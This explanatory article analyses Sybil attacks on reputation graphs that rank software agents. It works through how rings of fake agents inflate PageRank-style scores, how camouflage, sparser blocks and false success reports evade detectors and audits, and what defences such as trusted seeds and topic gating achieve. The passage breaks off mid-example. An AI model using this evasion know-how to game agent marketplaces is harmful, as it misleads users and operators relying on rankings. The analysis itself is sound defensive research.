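# Sybil attacks on agent reputation graphs: cross-domain and same-domain rings

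## How agents are ranked by their interactions, and what a Sybil attack is

An agent reputation graph is a network whose nodes are software agents and whose directed edges record calls, payments or ratings between them. A marketplace or search service can rank agents using the pattern of edges, on the principle that an agent is probably good if good agents rely on it. In a Sybil attack, one operator exploits this principle by running many fake agents and having them rely on each other.

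Software agents are programs, now mostly built around a large language model, that plan a task, call tools and act for a person or a company. Somebody can vet every agent inside a single company, but this stops working once agents deal with strangers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already meet unknown counterparties on the open internet, on infrastructure no single organisation controls. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to assemble a dataset of candidate superconductors. It might need a materials database, an index of papers and a unit converter, and have used none of them before. According to the paper, current marketplaces offer millions of skills and thousands of tool servers.

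The usual security checks don't help much with this choice. A code signature lets a buyer verify a program at the moment of publication, and a certificate identifies who operates a service. Chard and colleagues point out that neither shows how well the program or service works. The agents that have already used it have that evidence.

### From calls, payments and ratings to a graph

The most direct evidence for ranking agents is the calls they make to each other. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes that every caller report, each hour or each day, how many calls it made to each other agent, on which type of task, and how many succeeded. Callers have to report this because, unlike the web's public hyperlinks, a call is visible only to the two agents involved. In the first graph built from these reports, the edge from A to B is weighted by the number of calls A made to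 B, and older calls count less, with a half-life of between one and seven days. This weight combines calls across all types of task, so the graph doesn't show what the calls were about. A second graph, built from the same reports, gives more weight to calls that went well.

Payments can be easier to observe. x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in cryptocurrency, leaves a public record of each payment on a blockchain. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) treats each payment as the payer's endorsement of the service, with an edge weight that grows with the logarithm of the amount and decays with age. Ratings can also become edges. In an example from *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022), B rates C at 0.8, which gives the graph an edge from B to C with weight 0.8. Public registries such as ERC-8004,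 a draft Ethereum standard for agent identities and feedback, are another possible source. Data from any of these sources forms a weighted directed graph, in which each edge is an arrow with a number on it.

Simply counting arrows, or adding up the money paid, can rank a spam service above a good one. In an invented but realistic example from Shi and Joo, a spam service promises free tokens for a dollar and attracts 10,000 new wallets, while a good background-check service has 50 experienced customers who together pay $5,000. The spam service wins by 10,000 to 50 on number of payments and by two to one on money. Pooled ratings have a similar weakness, which anyone who can create accounts cheaply can exploit by creating a majority of the raters. Chard and colleagues simulated raters who gave every peer a zero. These raters did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached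 half of all raters, the system came to flag nearly every honest agent as bad.

The remedy is to weight each endorsement by the endorser's standing. This is circular, because the endorser's standing depends on the endorsements it receives, but the standings can be solved for together.

### PageRank on three agents

Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, solved the problem for web pages with PageRank. In the form that agent rankings use, the equation is:

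r = αMᵀr + (1−α)v

Here r is the list of reputations, one per agent, adding up to 1. M is a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of agent i's outgoing edge weight that goes to agent j, so each row adds up to 1. The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns, so that the multiplication adds up the reputation flowing into each agent. The damping factor α is the share of reputation that the edges pass along at each step, commonly 0.85. The starting reputation v, which some papers write as T, is what an agent gets regardless of its edges. Plain PageRank gives each of N agents a starting reputation of 1/N.

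Take three agents. A has called B three times and C once, B has called C twice, and C has called A five times. A therefore sends three quarters of its reputation to B and one quarter to C, while B sends everything to C, and C everything to A. With α = 0.85, each agent's share of the starting term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the equation splits into three:

- r_A = 0.05 + 0.85 r_C
- r_B = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.75 r_A
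- r_C = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.25 r_A + 0.85 r_B

Begin with one third each, put those numbers into the right-hand sides, and repeat with the results.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.263 | 0.404 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 0.263 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.357 |
| Limit | 0.359 | 0.279 | 0.363 |

The scores fluctuate at first and then settle. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that, in their version of the equation, the scores converge to the same values from any starting point, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most α. At α = 0.85, 57 rounds are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 10,000.

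A simple count of incoming calls would rank A first with five, and B and C tied with three each. PageRank ranks C first and B well behind, because C receives all the score B passes on, plus a quarter of what A passes on. The total number of calls an agent makes does not affect the scores either. If C had called A five hundred times instead of five, the table would not change, because C's outgoing share to A would still be 1.

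An agent gains reputation when another agent calls, pays or rates it, so a call from A to B raises B's score. Suppose a would-be manipulator, S, joins as a fourth agent and calls C, but no agent calls S. S ends with 0.0375, its starting share (0.15/4), however many times it calls C. The calls raise C's score a little, but S gains nothing from C, however high C ranks, unless C calls S back or passes reputation to it through other agents.

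### Rankings by topic

A single score has an obvious defect: an excellent tax adviser may know nothing about drug interactions. Haveliwala (2002), in *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, dealt with the corresponding problem on the web by computing one ranking per topic k:

r⁽ᵏ⁾ = αMᵀr⁽ᵏ⁾ + (1−α)v⁽ᵏ⁾

Only the starting reputation differs from topic to topic. For the medical ranking, v⁽ᵏ⁾ spreads the starting reputation evenly over pages already known to be medical and gives zero to all others. Haveliwala took 16 such lists from the top categories of a volunteer-edited web directory. When a query came in, a classifier estimated how far it belonged to each topic, and the final score mixed the 16 rankings in those proportions. (A warning for anyone who reads the original: its α is the share that comes from the starting reputation, the reverse of the use here, so its setting of 0.25 corresponds to a damping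 factor of 0.75.)

The table M stays the same for every topic, and this matters more than it may seem. Suppose that A and B in the example are finance agents and C is a medical one. The medical ranking gives all the starting reputation to C, and the finance ranking gives half each to A and B. The results are:

| Ranking | A (finance) | B (finance) | C (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.418 |
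| Finance | 0.360 | 0.305 | 0.335 |

A starts with no medical reputation and ends with 0.355, almost as much as it has in finance. This happens because C calls A, and the equation passes C's medical reputation along that edge even if the call was about an invoice. C, a medical agent, also ranks above B, a finance agent, in finance. A three-agent graph with a closed loop exaggerates the effect, but any graph in which agents call across subjects will show it to some degree.

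To do better, a ranking has to know what each interaction was about, and for this the agent papers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

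Raw embeddings separate subjects badly. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026), which proposes a ranking that weights edges by topic, reports that texts from different domains have cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.93 in common embedding models, because all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Subtracting the average vector from each embedding separates the domains better. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In Seliuchenko's data, this centring reduced the similarity between domains to between 0.25 and 0.60.

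This crowding can put irrelevant services at the top of search results. Shi and Joo rank each service by multiplying its reputation by the cosine between the query and the service's description. If an off-topic service still has a cosine of 0.87, a perfect match scores only about 15 percent higher on that measure. A 15 percent lead in reputation is then enough to put the off-topic service first, so a high-reputation finance service can top a medical search.

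### Sybil identities, rings and hubs

The term "Sybil attack" dates from 2002, when Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* used it for the forging of multiple identities in a peer-to-peer network, where computers deal with each other directly, without a central server. The definition distinguishes an entity, the party that controls a computer, from an identity, the name or key under which that party appears to others. Peer-to-peer networks often guard against a bad participant by giving the same job to several participants. This protection is lost if three of them are one entity using three identities.

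Douceur showed why a system can't prevent Sybil attacks by having established identities vouch for new ones. Suppose a system admits any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. An attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Resource tests, such as computational puzzles, limit an attacker only in proportion to its hardware, and only if every identity has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same machine for one identity after another. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to tie identities to entities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network meets.

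A reputation graph has the same problem because its edges are a form of vouching. A Sybil identity is one of several identities that a single operator secretly runs. A ring is a group of Sybil identities that direct edges at each other to raise their own reputation. Krishanamachari and Rajesh describe the same behaviour as "usage pumping", in which colluding agents repeatedly call one another to fabricate demand without doing any useful work.

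A hub is an honest agent with many connections and high reputation. In hub spam, fake agents send large numbers of calls or payments to hubs. Under PageRank, this raises the hub's reputation and gives away reputation that the ring could have kept circulating among its members. Hub spam directly benefits the ring only if hubs tend to call back, or if the ranking rewards activity or lets reputation flow backwards along an edge.

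It can also hurt the hub, depending on how the ranking normalises its edges. PageRank divides each edge by the sender's total, while the formula in Shi and Joo divides by the recipient's total, so the reputation a service earns from payments is α times a weighted average of its payers' reputations. New wallets with zero reputation therefore can't raise a spam service's reputation by paying it, which is the protection the design aims for. But they can lower the average for a service whose other payers have reputation, which Shi and Joo do not mention. If a service has 50 payers of equal reputation, and 50 zero-reputation wallets then pay it the same amounts, the reputation it earns from payments falls by half.

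### Cross-domain and same-domain attacks

A domain is a subject area, such as medicine or finance, in which an agent works and is ranked. An attack is cross-domain when the fake agents' domain differs from that of the agents or queries they target, and same-domain when the two match. For example, a ring of fake finance agents carries out a cross-domain attack when it spams medical hubs or tries to appear in medical searches, and a same-domain attack when it tries to reach the top of the finance listings. The ring can do both without changing the edges among its members, so a ranking that withstands its attack on medicine may still be vulnerable to its attack on finance.

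*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-topic", a term similar to "cross-domain", for a different kind of attack, in which attackers build up reputation in one subject and misuse it in another. In a simulation of 100 agents and five topics, the attackers did good work and praised each other in code generation, then delivered bad service in code review and security. When one global ranking covered all the topics, the attack succeeded 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent when callers picked providers at random. Separate rankings for each topic lowered the rate to 21.6 percent, about the same as random choice. The attackers earned part of their reputation honestly. By the time they did harm, they were working in the same subject as their victims, so the definitions above would call the attack same-domain.

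## Calculating how much a ring can gain when topics are ignored

A ring gains reputation because its members pass reputation to each other instead of to outsiders. In a ranking that ignores topics, the PageRank equation gives the size of this gain.

Suppose that all members of a ring are in the same position. Each has starting reputation T, and each receives as much from the ring as it sends into it. The retained share, w, is the fraction of a member's outgoing edge weight that stays inside the ring. The honest inflow, h, is the reputation that reaches each member along edges from honest agents, before damping. If each member has reputation x, it receives wx from the ring and h from outside, and the PageRank equation becomes:

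x = α(wx + h) + (1−α)T

Moving the terms with x to one side gives:

x = [(1−α)T + αh] / (1−αw)

With α = 0.85, an agent without incoming edges holds 0.15T. In a closed ring, the members call only each other and no honest agent calls them, so w = 1 and h = 0. Each member then holds 0.15T/0.15 = T, which is 6.7 times as much. This result doesn't depend on the number of members or calls, so two agents that call each other once gain as much per member as fifty agents that call each other repeatedly.

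Plain PageRank gives every agent the same T, so T is also the average score. The members of a closed ring therefore get an average reputation without doing any work. That can be enough to outrank most honest agents, because when a few agents hold most of the reputation, the majority score below average. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, note that PageRank scores on the web follow a power law, and they expect other real graphs to be skewed too.

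### Why damping does not remove the gain

Seliuchenko's argument that damping keeps rings in check applies only to a single pulse of reputation, which shrinks to 0.85⁵ = 0.44 of its size on each trip around a loop of five agents. PageRank gives every member a new 0.15T in every round. One member of the loop collects its own 0.15T, 0.85 of its neighbour's, 0.85² of the next one's, and so on, which comes to 3.71 times 0.15T. Each of these pulses then returns at 0.44 of its size, then at 0.20, then at 0.09, and so on. These repeats multiply the total by 1/(1−0.44) = 1.80, bringing it to 6.7 times 0.15T. The total is the same for a loop of any length, because a longer loop weakens the repeats but has more members to collect from.

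| Members in the loop | Gain from collecting members' starting reputation | Gain from repeated trips | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.85 | 3.60 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 1.80 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 6.41 | 1.04 | 6.7 |

The table also accounts for the smaller gain of three to four times that Hopcroft and Sheldon give for a two-page loop. Their figure corresponds to the factor of 3.60 from repeated trips, which is the whole gain for a page that already receives so much reputation from others that its partner's starting reputation hardly matters.

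An operator can also do better than the equal split. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) proves that the optimal attack on PageRank is a star. The operator picks one agent to promote, adds as many Sybil identities as possible, links each of them to that agent in both directions, and removes all edges to anyone else. With m helpers, the promoted agent's reputation is T(1 + αm)/(1 + α), where T is the average after the fakes have joined. Ten helpers give it 5.1T and a hundred give it 46T. The ring as a whole still averages T per member, but adding identities greatly helps an operator who needs only one agent at the top.

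Honest inflow raises the total further. In a ring with w = 1, each unit of h adds α/(1−α) = 5.7 units to a member's reputation, compared with 0.85 for an agent that keeps nothing in a ring. Seliuchenko states a "teleportation ceiling" for Sybil clusters, under which a cluster's reputation can't exceed its starting reputation plus an allowance for outside credentials. This holds for a ring that no honest agent calls, but it fails for a closed ring once an honest agent calls it, because the ceiling has no term for honest inflow.

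### What a ring loses by calling hubs

Under PageRank, every call to a hub lowers w, and with it the ring's reputation.

| Retained share (w) | Reputation per member, with no honest inflow | Gain over an agent nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00T | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.64T | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.41T | 2.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.28T | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.19T | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.15T | 1.0 |

A ring that makes nine calls to hubs for every eleven calls among its members has w = 0.55, and its gain drops from 6.7 to 1.9. The first few calls to hubs reduce the ring's reputation the most. A ring that sends a tenth of its weight to hubs loses more than a third of its reputation.

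The hubs would have to send something back to make this worthwhile. Setting x = T in the formula shows that the ring does as well as a closed ring when h = (1−w)T, meaning that each member receives as much from honest agents as it sends to them. At w = 0.55 this is 0.45T, which a hub with a reputation of 50T would supply by directing 0.9 percent of its outgoing weight to each member. That share is small, so hub spam could benefit the ring if it led hubs to call members in return, for instance because the hubs automatically try out new customers as suppliers.

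Seliuchenko reports that two malicious agents with 148 outgoing edges ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50, and attributes their low ranks to the dilution of their edges. The calculation supports that explanation, but it also means the result is weak evidence that the ranking resists rings, because an operator who understood the ranking would have sent fewer edges outside the ring.

### When calls to hubs help the attacker

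Hub spam raises a fake agent's reputation under several other ranking methods, including one that ignores the direction of edges. Suppose a hub has 900 calls with honest agents and a fake agent then calls it 100 times. When direction is ignored, a tenth of the hub's edge weight leads to the fake. If the hub has a reputation of 50T, the fake receives 0.85 × 5T from it. Adding the fake's own 0.15T brings its reputation to 4.4T, more than four times what it would have in a closed ring.

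Some rankings also score agents by whom they link to. The best-known is HITS, which Kleinberg introduced in 1999 to rank web pages. Each page gets an authority score, which adds up the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and a hub score, which adds up the authority scores of the pages it links to. A page can therefore have a high hub score without being popular itself. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) explains how a spammer can exploit this using only pages they create. The spammer gives some of these pages high hub scores by linking them to well-known authorities, then links them all to a target page, which gets a high authority score. The paper reports that spam had made HITS unusable by 2007.

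Recommendations based on similar buyers have the same weakness. A marketplace might show, next to each hub, other services that the hub's customers use. If 20 honest customers of a hub also use a rival of the ring's service, 30 fake customers who pay both the hub and the ring's service will put it above the rival, without the hub ever dealing with that service.

Finally, calls to hubs can disguise a ring. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) studies operators who sell fake followers or reviews. Many fake accounts linking to the same few customers form an unusually dense block in the graph, which detection methods look for. To appear normal, the fake accounts also follow celebrities or review popular products, which the paper calls camouflage. In its tests, each fake account had, on average, as many camouflage edges as fraudulent ones. A PageRank ring that did this would have w = 0.5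 and a gain of 1.7, so it would give up most of its reputation to escape detection.

FRAUDAR, the paper's detection algorithm, is designed to resist camouflage. It searches for the densest set of accounts and customers, where density is total edge weight per member and an edge to a target with d incoming edges has weight 1/log(d + 5). The algorithm starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the least suspicious node, and returns the densest set it found along the way, which is always at least half as dense as the densest possible set. Camouflage edges lead out of the fraudulent block and leave its targets' incoming edges unchanged, so they can't lower the block's density. If weights depended on the sender's total edges instead, an account that doubled its edges with camouflage could halve the weight of its fraudulent ones. PageRank weights edges this way, so a search for rings in a reputation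 graph should use the raw edges rather than PageRank's weights.

Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake reviewers and 200 fraudulent products in a 2,000 by 2,000 Amazon review graph. FRAUDAR found the fake reviewers with an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall, at most 1) above 0.95 once the planted block contained at least 4 percent of its possible edges, with or without camouflage. On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68 percent of its possible edges present. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged 57 percent of these followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 percent of other accounts with similar follower counts.

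The method still depends on density. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) notes that operators can evade it by reusing their accounts less, which spreads the same fraud over a sparser block. Operators can also disguise more than edges. According to *CAMERA* (2026), detectors that prune suspicious connections did well on Reddit data but poorly on Instagram, and fraudsters whose text resembles that of honest users are harder to find than the artificial anomalies in older benchmarks.

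### AgentRank-UC and its bounds

AgentRank-UC, the algorithm that Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose for ranking agents from callers' reports, is meant to limit rings by combining popularity with performance. It runs PageRank twice:

- x = αPᵀx + (1−α)v
- y = βQᵀy + (1−β)c

The usage score x comes from P, in which each edge weight is the caller's share of calls. The competence score y comes from Q, in which the number of calls is first multiplied by a factor that rises with reported success and quality and falls with delay, cost and risk. Here β is a second damping factor, and v and c are the starting reputations for usage and competence. The final score is proportional to xᵖy¹⁻ᵖ, where p is between 0 and 1, so an agent scores low if it is popular but bad, or good but unknown.

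The first theorem about Sybil attacks limits the usage score. If v_S is the ring's combined starting reputation and x_S its combined usage score, then:

(1−α)v_S ≤ x_S ≤ α + (1−α)v_S

The proof sums the PageRank equation over the ring's members. The ring always receives (1−α)v_S, and the edges add between 0 and α. For 5 fakes among 100 agents with equal starting reputations, v_S is 0.05, and the theorem allows the ring to hold between 0.75 and 85.75 percent of the total reputation.

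The ring could reach that ceiling only if every honest agent called nobody else. Without honest inflow it holds 0.05 at most. The useful question is what happens in between. If each honest agent sends a fraction q of its outgoing weight to a ring that keeps all of its own, the ring's total is:

x_S = [αq + (1−α)v_S] / (1−α+αq)

| Share of honest agents' outgoing weight that goes to the ring (q) | Ring's share of all reputation |
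|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 100% | 86% |

If honest agents send just one percent of their outgoing weight to the ring, its reputation doubles. The main danger for an operator of such a ranking is therefore a closed ring that has a few honest customers, whom it might attract with a cheap service or a free trial.

The second theorem covers the combined score. It assumes that collusion leaves the competence graph Q unchanged, so that the ring's share of competence, y_S, stays below 1. If v_min is the smallest starting reputation of any honest agent, the ring's share of the final score is at most A/(A + B), where:

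- A = (α + (1−α)v_S)ᵖ · y_S¹⁻ᵖ
- B = ((1−α)v_min)ᵖ · (1−y_S)¹⁻ᵖ

The theorem shows only that a ring can't take the entire ranking. With 5 fakes among 100 agents, p = 0.5 and y_S = 0.05, the limit is 0.85, hardly lower than the limit for usage alone. The theorem's result is much weaker than Krishanamachari and Rajesh's conclusion that even aggressive call pumping can't overwhelm a modest amount of competence outside the ring.

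Its assumption is also doubtful, even if everyone reports truthfully. Edge weights in Q contain the number of calls, so a member that calls its partners more often also raises their share of its competence edges. A closed ring doesn't need the extra calls, because the algorithm divides each edge in Q by the sender's total. If all of a member's calls go to the ring, the ring receives all of that member's competence score, however bad the reported results. Each member of a closed ring then ends up with its full starting reputation on both measures, and if β is also 0.85, the combined score still shows the gain of 6.7.

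False reports help a ring that divides its calls between members and hubs. Suppose only success counts, with a coefficient of 1. The factor for each call is then the negative natural logarithm of the failure rate, which is 0.69 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 4.61 for one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. If the ring sends 55 percent of its calls to members, reporting 99 percent success, and 45 percent to hubs, reporting 50 percent, its retained share in the competence graph becomes (0.55 × 4.61)/(0.55 × 4.61 + 0.45 × 0.69) = 0.89. The gain in competence rises from 1.9 to 4.1, so the ring recovers much of the gain it lost through hub spam.

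The basic reporting scheme doesn't prevent such lies, since the same operator controls both the caller and the called agent in a ring. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list "success inflation" among the threats and propose signatures, optional confirmations from the called agents, and random audits. A signature shows who sent a report but not whether it is true, and a colluding agent will confirm any number of calls. Audits would check the ring often enough. Five agents that all call each other on one type of task form 20 caller–callee pairs, and auditing 1 percent of pairs every hour would have a 99 percent chance of checking at least one of these within a day. But an audit that compares call records would find nothing wrong, since the calls really took place. Only independent evidence of the results, such as a proof from tamper-resistant hardware or a repeat of the task, could expose the false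 success rates. The paper's simulation of a Sybil clique omits this problem because it draws each outcome from the called agent's true ability.

### Why no symmetric ranking is Sybil-proof

No ranking formula can solve the problem if it treats all agents alike. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of edges, regardless of the agents' names. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its standing by adding Sybil identities.

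The proof works by copying the graph. Suppose a registry has 100 honest agents, with D ranked first. An attacker registers 100 fake agents and links them to each other exactly as the honest agents are linked. The graph now has two identical halves, so any symmetric ranking must give D's copy the same score as D, and the attacker ties for first place.

Farach-Colton and colleagues use the same construction to prove a broader result about every ranking that does not use a list of trusted agents. Any such ranking must give at least half of all reputation to one of the two halves, and that half could be the fake one. The proof assumes that identities and the edges between them are free, which is roughly true of unpaid calls but less true of payments with fees.

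The practical importance of the impossibility result is debatable. Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that its standard is very strict, since a ranking fails if a Sybil attack can improve any agent's position at all. A ranking could fail and still allow only small improvements. By the copying argument, however, an attacker can get half of all reputation, so a symmetric ranking can keep the gain small only by limiting how many identities the attacker can register.

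Cheng and Friedman also describe asymmetric rankings, which are based on paths or flows from a particular agent and can be Sybil-proof. For example, an observer can treat edge weights as pipe capacities and score each agent by the largest possible flow from the observer to that agent. If the edges from honest agents into a ring have a total capacity of 10, no member can score more than 10, regardless of how many members the ring has or how they connect to each other.

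### Ranking from a trusted starting point

PageRank becomes asymmetric if only trusted agents receive starting reputation. For everyone else T is 0, and the ring formula reduces to x = αh/(1−αw). A closed ring that receives no reputation from honest agents therefore has none, and neither does a copy of the entire graph. A ring that does receive some can still multiply it.

Farach-Colton and colleagues calculate the limit for an attacker who buys or hijacks existing agents. If an agent has reputation z and the attacker redirects all its edges into a closed ring, the reputation circulates there until the next restart, which comes after 1/(1−α) steps on average. The attacker's total is therefore at most about z/(1−α), or 6.7z. The multiplier is the same as before, but it now applies to reputation that takes money or effort to acquire. They say that a defender of the ranking can make the attacker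 spend money or effort in proportion to the reputation gained, for example by watching the most valuable agents closely, but that the attacker won't always have to.

Restarting from trusted agents makes the ranking less accurate. With a single trusted agent, that agent receives at least 15 percent of all reputation, because every restart leads to it. Among 100 equally good agents, its fair share would be 1 percent. Its neighbours benefit too, so the ranking partly measures closeness to the trusted agent. Farach-Colton and colleagues propose computing a separate ranking from each of k trusted agents, taking each agent's lowest score, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. An agent near one trusted starting point is usually far from another, so taking the minimum removes most of the favouritism. However, it may also reduce the resources needed for an attack by a factor of up to about 3k.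 The accuracy guarantee also requires a graph in which a random walk's position soon stops depending on where it began, and a marketplace of specialists who rarely deal with other fields might not meet that condition.

A different measure removes the multiplier. PageRank models a random walk that follows edges and restarts with probability 0.15 at each step, and an agent's score is the share of time the walk spends there. Hopcroft and Sheldon instead use the probability that the walk reaches the agent before its first restart. Repeated visits no longer count, so an agent can't raise its own score by changing its outgoing edges. For a two-agent loop with ordinary starting reputation, the new measure removes the 3.60 in the earlier table but leaves the 1.85, because walks that start at the partner still count. For 20 agents, it leaves nearly the whole gain. A trusted starting point removes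 what is left, since no walk starts inside the ring.

Liu and colleagues analyse the combination, with each caller starting the walk from itself. They prove that an agent that has already cut its edges to others then gains nothing from Sybil identities. If the ranking starts from the caller but keeps ordinary PageRank scores, a single fake partner still helps. Under either measure, a ring can still benefit from honest inflow, and it will have some if it wins real customers.

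All these schemes disadvantage newcomers. An honest agent that has just joined also has a reputation of 0 until an agent connected to the trusted ones calls it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh count it as a strength of AgentRank-UC that every newcomer has a positive score from the first day, but a ring gets that score for each identity it registers. As a compromise, they suggest that new identities begin with little influence and gain more over several reporting periods, or sooner if they put up a deposit or prove what software they run. This slows down an operator who wants to use the fakes right away, but an operator can avoid the delay by registering them well in advance.

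## How weighting edges by topic limits cross-domain influence

A ranking with a single score for all subjects lets a finance ring's inflated reputation count in medicine too. Haveliwala's separate rankings for each topic only partly prevent this, because their edges still carry every kind of reputation. A topic gate reduces the reputation an edge passes on when the interaction's topic doesn't match the sender's expertise. The idea grew out of research on web spam, which first used topics to sort trusted pages and later to weight links.

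### Dividing the trusted pages by topic

TrustRank is PageRank with the starting reputation restricted to pages that human experts have picked as trustworthy. Wu, Goel and Davison (2006), in *Topical TrustRank*, showed that it favours subjects with many trusted pages. Suppose the m trusted pages fall into topics with m₁, m₂, … pages, and that t₁, t₂, … are the scores computed from each topic's pages alone. The overall score t then satisfies:

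mt = m₁t₁ + m₂t₂ + …

In TrustRank, a topic with nine times as many trusted pages counts nine times as much. Popular subjects also attract more spammers, so a spammer who tricks a popular sports site into linking to a spam page can push that page above good pages on image processing. Topical TrustRank computes a separate score for each topic and adds the scores with equal weight.

In the paper's example of eight web pages, topic 1 has one trusted page and topic 2 has two. TrustRank gives a score of 0.085 to a page two links away from any trusted page, but only 0.060 to a page that the trusted page in topic 1 links to directly. Adding the topic scores with equal weight reverses the order, giving the first page 0.152 and the second 0.173. The paper treats this as an improvement because a page is more likely to be spam the further it is from a trusted one.

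The researchers tested the method on a crawl of about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a search company had labelled 3,589 as spam. A directory with 20 topics supplied 20,005 trusted sites. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each with a twentieth of the total score, and counted the spam sites in the top ten buckets. They used the same bucket sizes for the other rankings.

| Ranking | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
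|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Trusted sites split at random (average of ten runs) | 55 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with refinements | 33 |

The ten random splits serve as a control because their groups were the same sizes as the topics. Their results ranged from 46 to 74 spam sites, all worse than the split by topic. The refinements included using 326 finer topics and dropping the lower-scoring half of each topic's trusted sites. Some filtering was necessary because 95 of the labelled spam sites were in the directory.

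The second dataset, a 2001 crawl of 65 million pages, had no spam labels, so Wu and colleagues checked by hand samples of the pages that each method had demoted relative to PageRank. Spam made up 30 of 148 pages (20 percent) for TrustRank and 50 of 164 (30 percent) for Topical TrustRank.

Equal weights also make small subjects more attractive to spammers. Suppose 90 trusted pages cover sports and 10 cover image processing. Under TrustRank, each page starts with 1/100 of the total reputation. If the two topics count equally, each sports page starts with 1/180 and each image-processing page with 1/20. For a spammer, a link from a sports page becomes a little over half as valuable, while a link from an image-processing page becomes five times as valuable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method increases spam in smaller communities.

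Castillo and Davison (2011), in *Adversarial Web Search*, list Topical TrustRank as a correction for TrustRank's bias towards large communities. Topical TrustRank doesn't weight edges by topic, so a link from a sports page carries sports reputation whatever the link is about. Wu and colleagues suggest edge weighting only as future work. Each linked page would receive trust in proportion to its topical similarity to the page that links to it.

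In *Topical Link Analysis for Web Search*, Nie, Davison and Qi (2006) gave each page a separate score for each topic and modelled a reader who follows links and either stays on the same topic or switches to another. A page's topic scores add up to its ordinary PageRank, so a ring would keep its whole gain, divided among topics. Some reputation also crosses between topics. In a six-page example, a page purely about sport gets 19 percent of its score under arts because an arts page links to it.

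### TrustFlow's update rule

TrustFlow, which Seliuchenko proposed in March 2026, weights the edges themselves. An agent's reputation is a vector of 384 numbers in the same space as text embeddings. The vector's direction shows what the agent is known for, and its length shows how much reputation the agent has. In a search for a cardiologist, TrustFlow ranks agents by the dot product of their vectors and the query's embedding.

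The update rule resembles PageRank:

R[j] = α Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ f(R[i], eᵢⱼ) + (1−α)T[j] + C[j]

R[j] is the reputation of agent j, the sum runs over all agents i that call j, and α and M are the same as in PageRank. The embedding eᵢⱼ represents the text of the interaction between i and j and has length 1. T[j], the starting reputation, comes from the embeddings of j's public content, weighted by engagement and quality. C[j] adds credentials from outside the graph, such as a reputation on another platform.

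The function f is the topic gate. If it simply returned R[i], the rule would be PageRank applied to each of the 384 numbers separately. Seliuchenko compares several alternatives, of which three matter most here:

- Projection: f = max(0, R·e) e
- Squared gating: f = R ⊙ e², where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry
- Scalar gating: f = max(0, cos(R, e)) R

Projection passes on only the part of the sender's reputation that lies in the direction of the interaction's topic. Squared gating multiplies each entry of the sender's reputation by the square of the matching entry of e. Scalar gating passes on the sender's whole reputation, scaled by how closely it matches the topic. None of the three can enlarge a difference between two reputation vectors, so the scores converge as they do in PageRank.

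Reputation that a gate blocks is lost, but the edge still uses part of the sender's outgoing weight. A finance ring that sends medical texts to hubs therefore retains a smaller share of its reputation and passes on very little.

This penalty largely disappears in TrustFlow's simpler version for fixed domains. That version uses a separate table of edge weights for each domain and rescales each agent's weights within each table to add up to 1. Suppose a finance ring sends 55 percent of its calls to its own members, about finance, and 45 percent to hubs, about medicine. The calls to hubs hardly appear in the finance table, so the ring's retained share is close to 1 instead of 0.55. Separating the domains keeps the ring's influence out of medicine but lets it spam medical hubs with almost no loss to its finance score.

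### A finance agent calls a medical hub

A case with two domains shows what the gates do. Let finance be the direction (1, 0) and medicine (0, 1). A finance agent with reputation (1, 0) calls a medical hub and sends it all its outgoing weight. Before damping, the hub receives:

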